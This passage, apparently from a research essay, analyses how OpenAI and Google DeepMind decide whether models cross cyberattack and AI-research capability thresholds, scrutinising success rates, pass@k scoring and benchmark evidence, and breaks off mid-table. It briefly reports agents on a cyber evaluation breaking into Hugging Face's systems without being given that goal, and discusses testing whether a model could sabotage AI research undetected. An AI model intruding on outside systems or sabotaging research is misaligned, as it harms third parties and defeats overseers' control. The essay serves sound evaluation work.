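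For the industry as a whole, it goes further and recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that threat actors won't become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. So the threshold is about substitution, while the standard that developers should then meet is about uplift. Without safeguards, a model like Mythos 5 gives threat actors the kind of help that the standard is meant to prevent, but the standard doesn't apply because the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

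## Cyberattack: how OpenAI decided that Astra met its Critical threshold

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. To reach that conclusion, it had to decide how much success counts as "can", which it had not had to do for ChatGPT agent.

### What the wording limits

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the exploit condition if, equipped with tools, it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. It meets the attack condition if, given a high-level goal, it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

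| Wording | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "can identify and develop" | The work: the model must both find the flaw and build the exploit | How often it must succeed at both |
| "all severity levels" | The range of flaws, up to the worst | Whether one example at each level is enough |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The range of targets and the strength of their defences | How many is "many", and which defences make a system "hardened" |
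| "without human intervention" | Autonomy | Whether a person may pick the target, or check the result and send the model back |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Autonomy, through the instructions | How specific the goal may be |

These phrases cover breadth and autonomy fairly well. None of them specifies how often the model must succeed, how many attempts it can make or how much those attempts can cost. A model that got into fifty hardened systems would satisfy the exploit condition whether it got into each one on its first run or after 10,000 failed runs.

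The omission of cost is a little surprising, because OpenAI considers cost elsewhere in the framework. When it decides which kinds of risk to track, it asks whether people could already cause the same outcome at the same scale and "for that cost" with existing tools. It also says it worries about novel cyber operations because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Skilled human teams already find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, but slowly and at great expense. A model changes the threat mainly by making such exploits cheap or frequent, and whether it does depends on its success rate.

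The thresholds also depend heavily on the word "hardened", which means that someone has added defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Nearly all widely used software has some. The High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets" and the Critical threshold just "hardened" ones, so part of the gap between OpenAI's two levels depends on the word "reasonably".

### OpenAI's own paraphrases

OpenAI has explained the High and Critical levels in terms that don't quite match its framework. Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

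OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December post, describes High as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A model also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This second condition is laxer than the framework, because helping is easier than automating. The zero-day condition is stricter than the framework and comes close to the exploit condition for Critical. Read literally, the two texts separate High from Critical by whether the model can build such an exploit for one well-defended system or can do so alone for many, and not by its success rate.

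In the September 2026 announcement, OpenAI also paraphrased Critical, writing that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The framework already assumed tools, but "access" is new and may narrow the claim considerably. It could mean access to a version of the model with fewer restrictions, or to the target's source code. Anyone can get the source code of an open-source browser, but an attacker might have to steal the source code of a power station's control software.

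"Without a person guiding each step" is looser than "without human intervention", since a person could still guide some steps. The paraphrase also omits the phrase about severity levels and replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems". It probably didn't affect the decision, because it was a summary for general readers and the same post sets out the formal conditions further down. Those conditions are almost unchanged from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

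### How OpenAI scored its tests for High

OpenAI had dealt with success rates more carefully when it tested for High, the level below Critical. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, describes three automated tests for High. OpenAI chose them after looking at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and finding that each had required skill in discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.

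For discovery, OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a vulnerable system or solve a similar puzzle to retrieve a hidden string. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 46%.

OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It reported pass@1 over three runs, so the model got no credit for retries. OpenAI said consistency matters because a consistent model finds flaws at a lower cost and may evade detection systems that look for large numbers of attempts. Measuring consistency separately is sensible, since an attacker can retry easily in private but risks detection on a monitored network.

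The choice of measure can make a model look more or less capable. In December, OpenAI reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If OpenAI also scored those models at pass@12, and all the challenges were equally hard, a score of 76% would mean that about 11% of individual attempts succeeded. That rate could still matter to an attacker. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI thought models able to work longer on their own were making brute-force attacks possible, which rely on many attempts.

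The third test, Cyber Range, checked whether a model could carry out a whole operation in an emulated network. OpenAI described excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because Cyber Range had no active defenders who might notice and disrupt the model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. By OpenAI's own rule, this showed only that the model might be High. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no definitive evidence either way, and it treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

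The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, but OpenAI kept it below High because it lacked the necessary consistency. *Model Evaluation*, a report on the same model by Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, similarly attributes the model's failures in long operations to limited reliability in combining techniques rather than missing techniques. So OpenAI has already kept one model below a threshold by requiring something like dependable success.

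That requirement may have rested on a very small difference. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't publish the cut-off in the card, and its Safety Advisory Group considered other evidence too. But if CVE-Bench decided whether a model was consistent enough, the cut-off was between 87% and 90%, and GPT-5.2-Codex could have met it with luckier runs.

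OpenAI has no equivalent test for Critical. In its governance document for regulators, it lists "consistency in operations" among the examples for the tier that corresponds to High. The examples for the top tier include sustained operations without human help, but not consistency. A model at the top tier presumably has the abilities of the tier below, but consistency against ordinary web applications doesn't imply consistency against hardened targets.

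### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol at High. The model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but in testing it couldn't carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

Four weeks later, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from a few days of evaluations and the views of experts that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

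On August 18, OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that the model may have reached a critical threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI didn't say this until September 1, after what it described as more evidence and additional evaluations.

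Development continued after the finding because OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. On August 28, it had also restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had imposed the restrictions on Astra during the weeks when it only suspected that the model was Critical, so the evidence gathered in August had more effect on the model's classification than on development.

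### The benchmark results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) contains most of the evidence. It includes success rates on sets of tasks and existence proofs, which are single demonstrations that something is possible. The main rates stated in the text are below. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench are Irregular's tests, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | How a task counts as solved | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
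|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | Best results of five attempts, with partial credit | 100% | Not stated in the text |
| SRE-Bench: 262 programs to analyse without their source code | pass@4 | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, nearly all with unknown flaws | Model retrieves a protected string; attempts not stated | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges in real software and hardware | Solved; attempts not stated | 38% | 15% |
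| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack scenarios | Solved at least once | 90% | 60% |
| The same scenarios | Average over attempts | 59% | 27% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench means that Astra exploited every one of the 41 flaws, to the point of running its own code on the target, at least once in five attempts. In principle this could happen with only 20% of the individual runs succeeding. In practice a model with such a low success rate would almost certainly have missed some of the flaws. If the chance of success per attempt is $p$ for every flaw, and attempts are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

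$$\left(1-(1-p)^5\right)^{41},$$

which falls below 5% when $p$ is less than about 41%. If some flaws are harder than others, the average success rate has to be higher still. So the result is good evidence that Astra usually succeeded, or came fairly close to it, even though the scoring rule only required one success in five.

ExploitBench is weaker evidence about the threshold. It gives the model known flaws with their descriptions and fixes, so it tests whether the model can develop exploits, not whether it can discover zero-days. The target is a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, and not a complete browser. OpenAI also thinks Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized.

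OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 severe flaws in the same engine that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. This test is more informative, but OpenAI's written account of it is vague, saying only that Astra had "much higher" rates of code execution than Sol while using far fewer tokens, the units in which a model's output is measured. The text omits both the rates and the number of attempts per flaw. "Much higher" also compares one model with another, while the threshold requires a comparison with some fixed standard. During the same test, Astra also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities. This shows that Astra can find and exploit such vulnerabilities, which is closer to the wording of the exploit condition than the rate the test was designed to measure.

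For ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, OpenAI reports how Astra's success rate varied with the number of tokens it used. Of all the measures in the card, this is the closest to what the threshold lacks, because it shows the success rate for a given amount of effort. A reader could combine this curve with the price of tokens to calculate the cost of an exploit. But the Critical threshold doesn't specify which point on the curve would be too high.

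The cyber part of the card also gives no cut-offs in its text, whereas the biology part gives one for each test. For example, the cut-off on a set of questions about laboratory protocols is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI may have set cut-offs for cybersecurity too, but a reader of the card can't tell whether 45.5% on Sandbox Bench was above or below the cut-off. With only 22 targets, that score also has a wide 95% interval, from about 24% to 68%.

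### Two working exploit chains

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra much longer assignments, asking it to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system. The model ran at the highest effort setting with web access, the targets' source code and standard research tools. It could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself, which OpenAI calls subagents.

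Astra succeeded against both. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. These results show that Astra can succeed, but not how often. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" such evaluations and describes the outcomes of two. It doesn't say how many others there were, whether any failed, or how many runs each success took.

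The success rate that can be inferred depends heavily on the number of runs, which is missing. If the browser test was a single run, its one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, just as 20 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. If both tests were single runs, no others took place, and the two targets were equally hard, the lower bound rises to 22%. If there were ten runs, of which eight failed, the observed success rate is 20%.

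It is also unclear what would count as one attempt, because a run with 64 subagents contains many. If each subagent had an independent 5% chance of finding what it needed, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. A single run that appears to be pass@1 may therefore be closer to pass@64. The test is still fair, because an attacker could organise the work in the same way, but any success rate from it would need to be reported with the run's size and cost.

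OpenAI strictly limited human help: its experts could supervise the model for safety and validate results, but they couldn't give it ideas or steer its research. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Read literally, "without human intervention" might rule this out, because people noticed the problem and sent the model back. That objection seems weak, because an attacker would notice as soon as the exploit failed on a real target and would ask the model for the same change.

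### "Hardened" targets that held

Irregular's results in the card agree with OpenAI's on how much Astra had improved, but it is less clear that they agree on hardened targets. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and one of the flaws it found let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

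Both sets of results can be right. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI also used very long runs with many subagents, and the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Astra's seven failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 35%, if it tried each challenge once and all seven were equally hard.

How much Irregular's failures should count against the finding depends on what "can" means. If it means that the model has succeeded once, or succeeds within a realistic number of attempts, one tester's success outweighs the failure of another who put in less effort. This reading fits OpenAI's policy of treating every test result as a lower bound. If "can" means that the model succeeds reliably, the failures are fairly important evidence against the finding.

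No single published test covers every part of the exploit condition. FrontierCyber tested Astra on many real systems, but the fully hardened ones withstood its attacks. The browser and operating system tests used hardened targets, but only two. Astra had high success rates on ExploitBench, but on flaws that were already known. OpenAI seems to acknowledge this by introducing its conclusion with "All together". The inference from these results to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is plausible, since a model that can get through a modern browser's defences can probably get through many others, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it made that inference.

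OpenAI also doesn't state which of the two conditions Astra met. Its paraphrase and most of its evidence are about exploits. For the attack condition, the most relevant results come from Irregular's scenarios, where Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. In a separate set of smaller challenges, Astra averaged 100% on simulating network attacks and 52% on evading detection. Evading detection matters mainly when an attacker uses an exploit, not while developing it.

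### Would another reading of "can" have changed the verdict?

The verdict appears to rest on reading the threshold as "has done it once", with the benchmarks as support for the reading "does it within a realistic number of attempts". The two exploit chains are the only published results on hardened products, and OpenAI reports them as single successes. The second reading is plausible because each chain took a day or two rather than thousands of runs, and because Astra's success rates on easier tasks were far above Sol's.

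OpenAI would almost certainly have taken longer to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold if it had required dependable success. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges and 45.5% of the Sandbox Bench targets, so it would have failed even a requirement to succeed more than half the time. The delay might have been short, given that the FrontierCyber figure more than doubled between models released eight weeks apart. Requiring dependable success would still have been a mistake for the exploit condition, because a model that succeeds a third of the time produces a working exploit after three attempts on average. The requirement is easier to justify for the attack condition, where retries are riskier.

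If OpenAI had read the threshold as requiring only one success, it might have reached a finding of Critical earlier. Sol solved one Sandbox Bench target and 34 FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes each solved challenge as a compromise of a current, commonly used system, though under controlled conditions. It adds that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the vulnerabilities. So if "can" requires only one success and any real system counts, Sol had met the core of the exploit condition by July, and GPT-5.5 may have met it before that.

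Sol stayed below the Critical threshold because of the word "hardened". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but didn't produce a complete working chain on its own "under the conditions tested". Astra did produce one. As far as the published evidence shows, a single success therefore separated Critical from High for a hardened browser.

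A difference that small can depend on how much effort goes into testing each model. If Sol had a 5% chance of building a full chain in each run, five runs would have produced nothing 77% of the time, and fifty runs would probably have produced at least two successes. OpenAI may still have been right about Sol, since the rise from 4.5% to 45.5% on Sandbox Bench suggests a real difference between the models, not just luck. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave Sol as many hours and subagents as it gave Astra.

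If a single success is enough, an earlier model may also have met the attack condition. In the incident that delayed OpenAI's training runs, agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently without anyone giving them that goal. According to Axios, the model responsible was an unreleased one other than Astra. The break-in looks close to devising and executing an attack from end to end, but OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has designated as Critical. Perhaps the company didn't regard Hugging Face's systems as hardened, or the strategy as novel. If so, the decision depended on words that the framework doesn't define.

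## Google DeepMind: a success rate set inside the scoring rule

Google DeepMind's capability thresholds don't include a success rate either, but the scoring rule for its cyber tests comes close to setting one. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts, which was 75 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A model that succeeds in about 1% of its attempts has an even chance of passing such a challenge. Whether 1% is a sensible level depends on how Google uses the result, which is mainly as an early warning.

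### Thresholds worded as expected harm

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research are below, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with limited or moderate resources, in attack scenarios that Google has defined, so much that it causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
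| Cyber uplift 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift" with very damaging cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on the same "severe" scale |
| AI research, acceleration 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| AI research, automation 1 | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

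"Sufficient uplift" is less open than OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance, because it means enough uplift to cause a certain amount of harm. Let $S$ be the yearly expected harm that counts as severe. With $A$ attempts a year and harm $H$ per success, as in the earlier formula for expected harm, a model reaches the level when it raises the success rate by

$$p_1 - p_0 = \frac{S}{A \times H}.$$

Suppose "severe" meant \$1 billion a year and each successful attack did \$500 million of damage. With 20 attempts a year, the model would have to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. With 2,000 attempts, 0.1 percentage points would be enough. So the wording doesn't imply any particular success rate, and a very low rate can meet the threshold if enough people try.

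A model could also reach the level without changing the success rate. If it made attacks much cheaper and the number of attempts rose tenfold as a result, expected harm would also rise tenfold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats cyber risk similarly. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts on each attack to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could automate.

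Expected harm seems the right basis for a threshold, but nobody outside Google can calculate it. The framework gives no figure for "severe" harm, or for the "significant but not severe" harm that defines the lower CBRN tier Google added in April. It does define "additional" harm as harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google acknowledges that its estimates for CBRN scenarios are highly uncertain and uses them only to indicate magnitude.

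The phrase is also ambiguous about whether the expected harm has to be severe or only the attack itself. For example, a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1,000 expected deaths. Google probably means that the 1,000 expected deaths would have to count as severe, because the other reading would cover almost any model that helps a little with a very bad attack.

Of the two AI-research levels, the acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so evaluators must measure the pace of progress rather than a success rate. The automation level uses "can", but its cost condition limits how often the model may fail. If an attempt at a research task costs a tenth of what the human team would cost, the model can fail nine times out of ten and still match the team on price, provided that spotting the failures costs nothing.

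### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which it describes as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, so that it can notice when a model is close to a critical level. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The faster models improve between assessments, the earlier the alert has to come. In the framework's first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 instead ties assessments to the first outside release of a new frontier model, or to a later version with materially greater capabilities. Capabilities can rise a lot in one generation. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest cyber challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the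 critical level had corresponded to a score of 11, an alert set at 10 would have come too late, because Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed both at once.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than the real task. However, Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't state the alert thresholds as numbers in its text, so outsiders can't see where they were or how far they move. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk complains more broadly that the framework relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

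The CBRN alert shows why the missing number matters. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025, and Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind explains that it had updated its framework in between, and that the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, and red-teaming and outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro also found little uplift, but the more capable model ended up further from an alert because Google had changed the alert.

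### One success in 75 attempts

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Google's older cyber tests as 13 in-house capture-the-flag challenges, 13 from the training site Hack The Box and three on detecting vulnerabilities. Google has since retired them because they added little to a newer "key skills" benchmark of 50 challenges. These cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve are "hard", and each tests a single bottleneck in an attack, such as developing an exploit for a known flaw.

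The model can run commands and scripts and search the web. A challenge counts as solved if the model retrieves the hidden string in at least one attempt. Google raised the number of attempts for newer models to get a better signal on "difficult, low-probability tasks", but the number still varies widely between models. The last two columns below are calculated with the pass@k formula.

| Model | Attempts per challenge | Success rate that gives an even chance of "solved" | Chance that a 1% success rate counts as "solved" |
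|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 6.7% to 2.3% | 10% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 1.4% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 0.9% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0.7% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 0.3% | 87% |

The standard for "solved" was therefore stricter for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rise from 6 to 11 is more impressive because the newer model had fewer chances. But Gemini 3 Pro could also take more steps per attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these differences rule out a strict comparison.

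Two of the eleven successes came from unintended shortcuts. Google counted them because its experts thought that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that Gemini 3 Pro could probably have solved both as intended. Without these two successes, the score would be 9 out of 12.

The scoring rule matters much more. Because one successful attempt is enough to solve a challenge, a score of 11 is possible with anywhere from 11 successes in 900 attempts (1.2%) to 825 (92%). Statistics narrow this range only slightly. If the twelve challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 1.4% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of scoring 11 or more. If a challenge counted as solved only when more than half of the attempts at it succeeded, Gemini 3 Pro's score could be anything from 0 to 11. OpenAI's perfect score on 41 browser flaws was much more informative about Astra's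 success rate, since OpenAI allowed only five attempts at each.

Two imaginary models illustrate the difference. Model A succeeds in 3% of attempts at every challenge, while Model B succeeds in 90% of attempts at eleven challenges and always fails the twelfth.

| Rule for "solved" | Model A, expected score out of 12 | Model B, expected score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 75 attempts | 10.8 | 11 |
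| At least one success in 12 attempts | 3.7 | 11 |
| Success on a single attempt | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| More than half of 75 attempts | 0 | 11 |

Google's rule gives the two models almost the same score. Gemini 3 Pro is probably somewhere between them, and Google could say where by publishing the number of successful attempts for each challenge.

### What a score of zero rules out

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 put it above the cyber alert threshold. Google still concluded that the model was below the critical level, and the main published reason is the model's score on a second, harder set of 13 challenges. These simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, map what lies behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish.

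Here the lenient rule makes the result stronger. With a single attempt at each challenge, a model with a 3% success rate would score zero about two times out of three. With 75 attempts at each, it would probably solve eleven or twelve of the 13. Google DeepMind gives 75 as the number of attempts for Gemini 3 Pro without distinguishing between the two sets of challenges. If that number applies to these 13, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for any one of them is 3.9%.

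A low success rate at complete attacks doesn't settle whether the model reaches the threshold. The cyber level is about uplift, meaning help to a human attacker, while the 13 challenges test whether the model can carry out an attack alone. A model that always completes three of four stages but never the fourth scores zero, yet it would be very useful to an attacker who can do the fourth. Google treats "full or partial automation" of the key skills as the way AI would make attacks cheaper, and Gemini 3 Pro had just solved nearly all the hard challenges that test those skills one at a time.

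So the zero is good evidence against autonomous attacks but much weaker evidence against uplift. Google also relied on its security experts' review of the results and on outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had difficulty with hard ones.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, used two methods to estimate how far a model was from success on tasks it never completed. Neither method requires waiting for a rare success.

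For the milestone method, Google DeepMind's researchers split a task into stages. When the agent failed a stage, they completed it for the agent and let it continue, so they could measure its success rate at every stage. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on the whole task.

An agent that passes each of four stages 20% of the time has an estimated overall success rate of 0.16%. Observing one complete success would take 625 full runs on average, but a few dozen runs of each stage are enough for a rough estimate.

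The other method measures how much help the agent needs. At each step, a human expert picks the best of several actions the model proposes. The researchers count this help in bits, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. Picking one of eight actions provides three bits, so ten such choices provide 30 bits, which corresponds to a chance of about one in a billion.

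Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, on tasks whose true success rate they could also measure. The milestone method underestimated the rate for many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it for all of them, by a larger margin. This could be because an agent can sometimes reach the goal by a route that skips a milestone, which the milestone method's product leaves out, while the expert method assumes that only the chosen action would have worked. If four of the eight actions at each step were good enough, the true chance of getting through ten steps would be about one in a thousand, a million times the expert method's estimate.

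Both methods therefore tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The milestone method could still help with the 13 attack simulations, because stage-by-stage results would show whether Gemini 3 Pro failed at every stage or only at one that a person could take over.

### The best of 16 runs in AI research

For AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out two that need internet access. The tasks take people several hours, and each has a score, normalised against a human-written solution, instead of a pass mark. Gemini 3 Pro made 24 two-hour runs. Google then repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and took the highest score in each, to represent a total budget of 32 hours per task.

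Google made a sensible exception for one task, using the average score because the agent can't see its own score and so can't pick out its best attempt. In the cyber challenges, the model can verify its success by finding the hidden string, so counting a single success makes sense.

Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, but its overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, again with no number in the text. Taking the best of 16 runs strengthens both this result and the earlier zero out of 13, because even a generous score didn't reach the threshold.

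Google applied a much stricter standard of success to a related risk than it did in the cyber challenges, where one success in 75 counted as being able to do something. Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research and found that it did not consistently succeed at complex tasks with many steps. Google treated this inconsistency as a reason for reassurance. Its experts agreed that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through such sabotage, noting that it "cannot yet reliably execute end-to-end complex sabotage workflows without intervention".

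Sabotage and exploits could reasonably be treated differently, because a failed act of sabotage inside a company might expose the model, while a failed exploit on the attacker's own computer exposes nobody. But a model that works on thousands of research tasks has thousands of chances to sabotage them, so its unreliability is reassuring only if Google would catch the failures.

### Does the rule exaggerate what a model can do?

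Most people would not say that a model can do something it fails at 74 times out of 75. "11 out of 12 challenges solved" is therefore a misleading description of ability unless the number of attempts appears next to it.

The rule is easier to defend as an early warning. A false alarm leads to more analysis and perhaps to safeguards that weren't needed yet, while a missed alarm could mean releasing a dangerous model without them. The next model may also succeed far more often at tasks its predecessor managed once. A serious attacker could also make many more than 75 attempts. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 75 attempts at a challenge 93% of the time, but someone who ran it several thousand times would probably succeed. The rule may therefore understate the danger for work that an attacker can do privately.

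The scoring rule fits some of the skills in the benchmark better than others. Staying hidden during an operation is one of the four areas, and an intruder who stays hidden in only one of 75 attempts will get caught. OpenAI dealt with this by testing consistency separately, while Google uses the same rule for all four areas.

The rule also discards the success rate, because it counts a challenge as "solved" whether the model succeeds once in 75 attempts or once in two. Google needs that figure most, since it says the challenges aim to estimate how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs on average. Suppose a specialist charges \$10,000 for an exploit and each attempt with the model costs \$50. An exploit then costs \$3,750 on average if the model succeeds once in 75 attempts, and \$100 if it succeeds once in two. If each attempt costs \$200 instead, an exploit at the lower success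 rate costs \$15,000 on average, and the attacker is better off hiring the specialist.

On balance, the rule seems right for triggering an alert but a poor basis for deciding what to do next, because a sensitive alert stops being informative once it has been triggered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger Google's cyber alert. The alert was still on for Gemini 3 Pro and, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026 and was also placed below the critical level by Google. After that first alert, decisions depended on harder tests and expert judgment.

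Google's summary for Gemini 4 Argon, from autumn 2026, was that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including the critical levels for cyber and for biological information, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses AI research more broadly, and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration but some automation of individual components.

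"Cannot rule out approaching" is a strange finding, because any model above an alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro was, is arguably already approaching the critical level (CCL). In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google uses the stronger label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", only for a model that might already have reached that level. Google reported a significant step up in capability and added safeguards, so its practical response is clearer than its verdict. thezvi also complains that the report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean.

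Another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed in late October, at first only for selected cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that it scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, the set of known flaws that OpenAI also used for Astra. If 54.8% is the share of single attempts that succeed, and the flaws are about equally hard, Carbon would have a better than 99% chance of exploiting an average flaw within 75 attempts. If it is the share of flaws exploited at least once in many attempts, Carbon's success rate per attempt could be a small fraction of 54.8%.

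## Independent test reports that state their rate: the UK cyber range and METR's time horizon

Google publishes how many challenges Gemini solved, but not how often it solved each one. Two outside testers do publish success rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts how many times a model completes a simulated cyberattack. METR estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%. A published rate lets readers check which meanings of "can" a model satisfies, even if the threshold doesn't specify one.

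### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test "The Last Ones" takes place in a simulated company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, it has to move from machine to machine using reconnaissance, exploits, stolen credentials and reverse engineering. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model has standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

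In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

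| Model | Attempts that completed the attack | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Below 26% |
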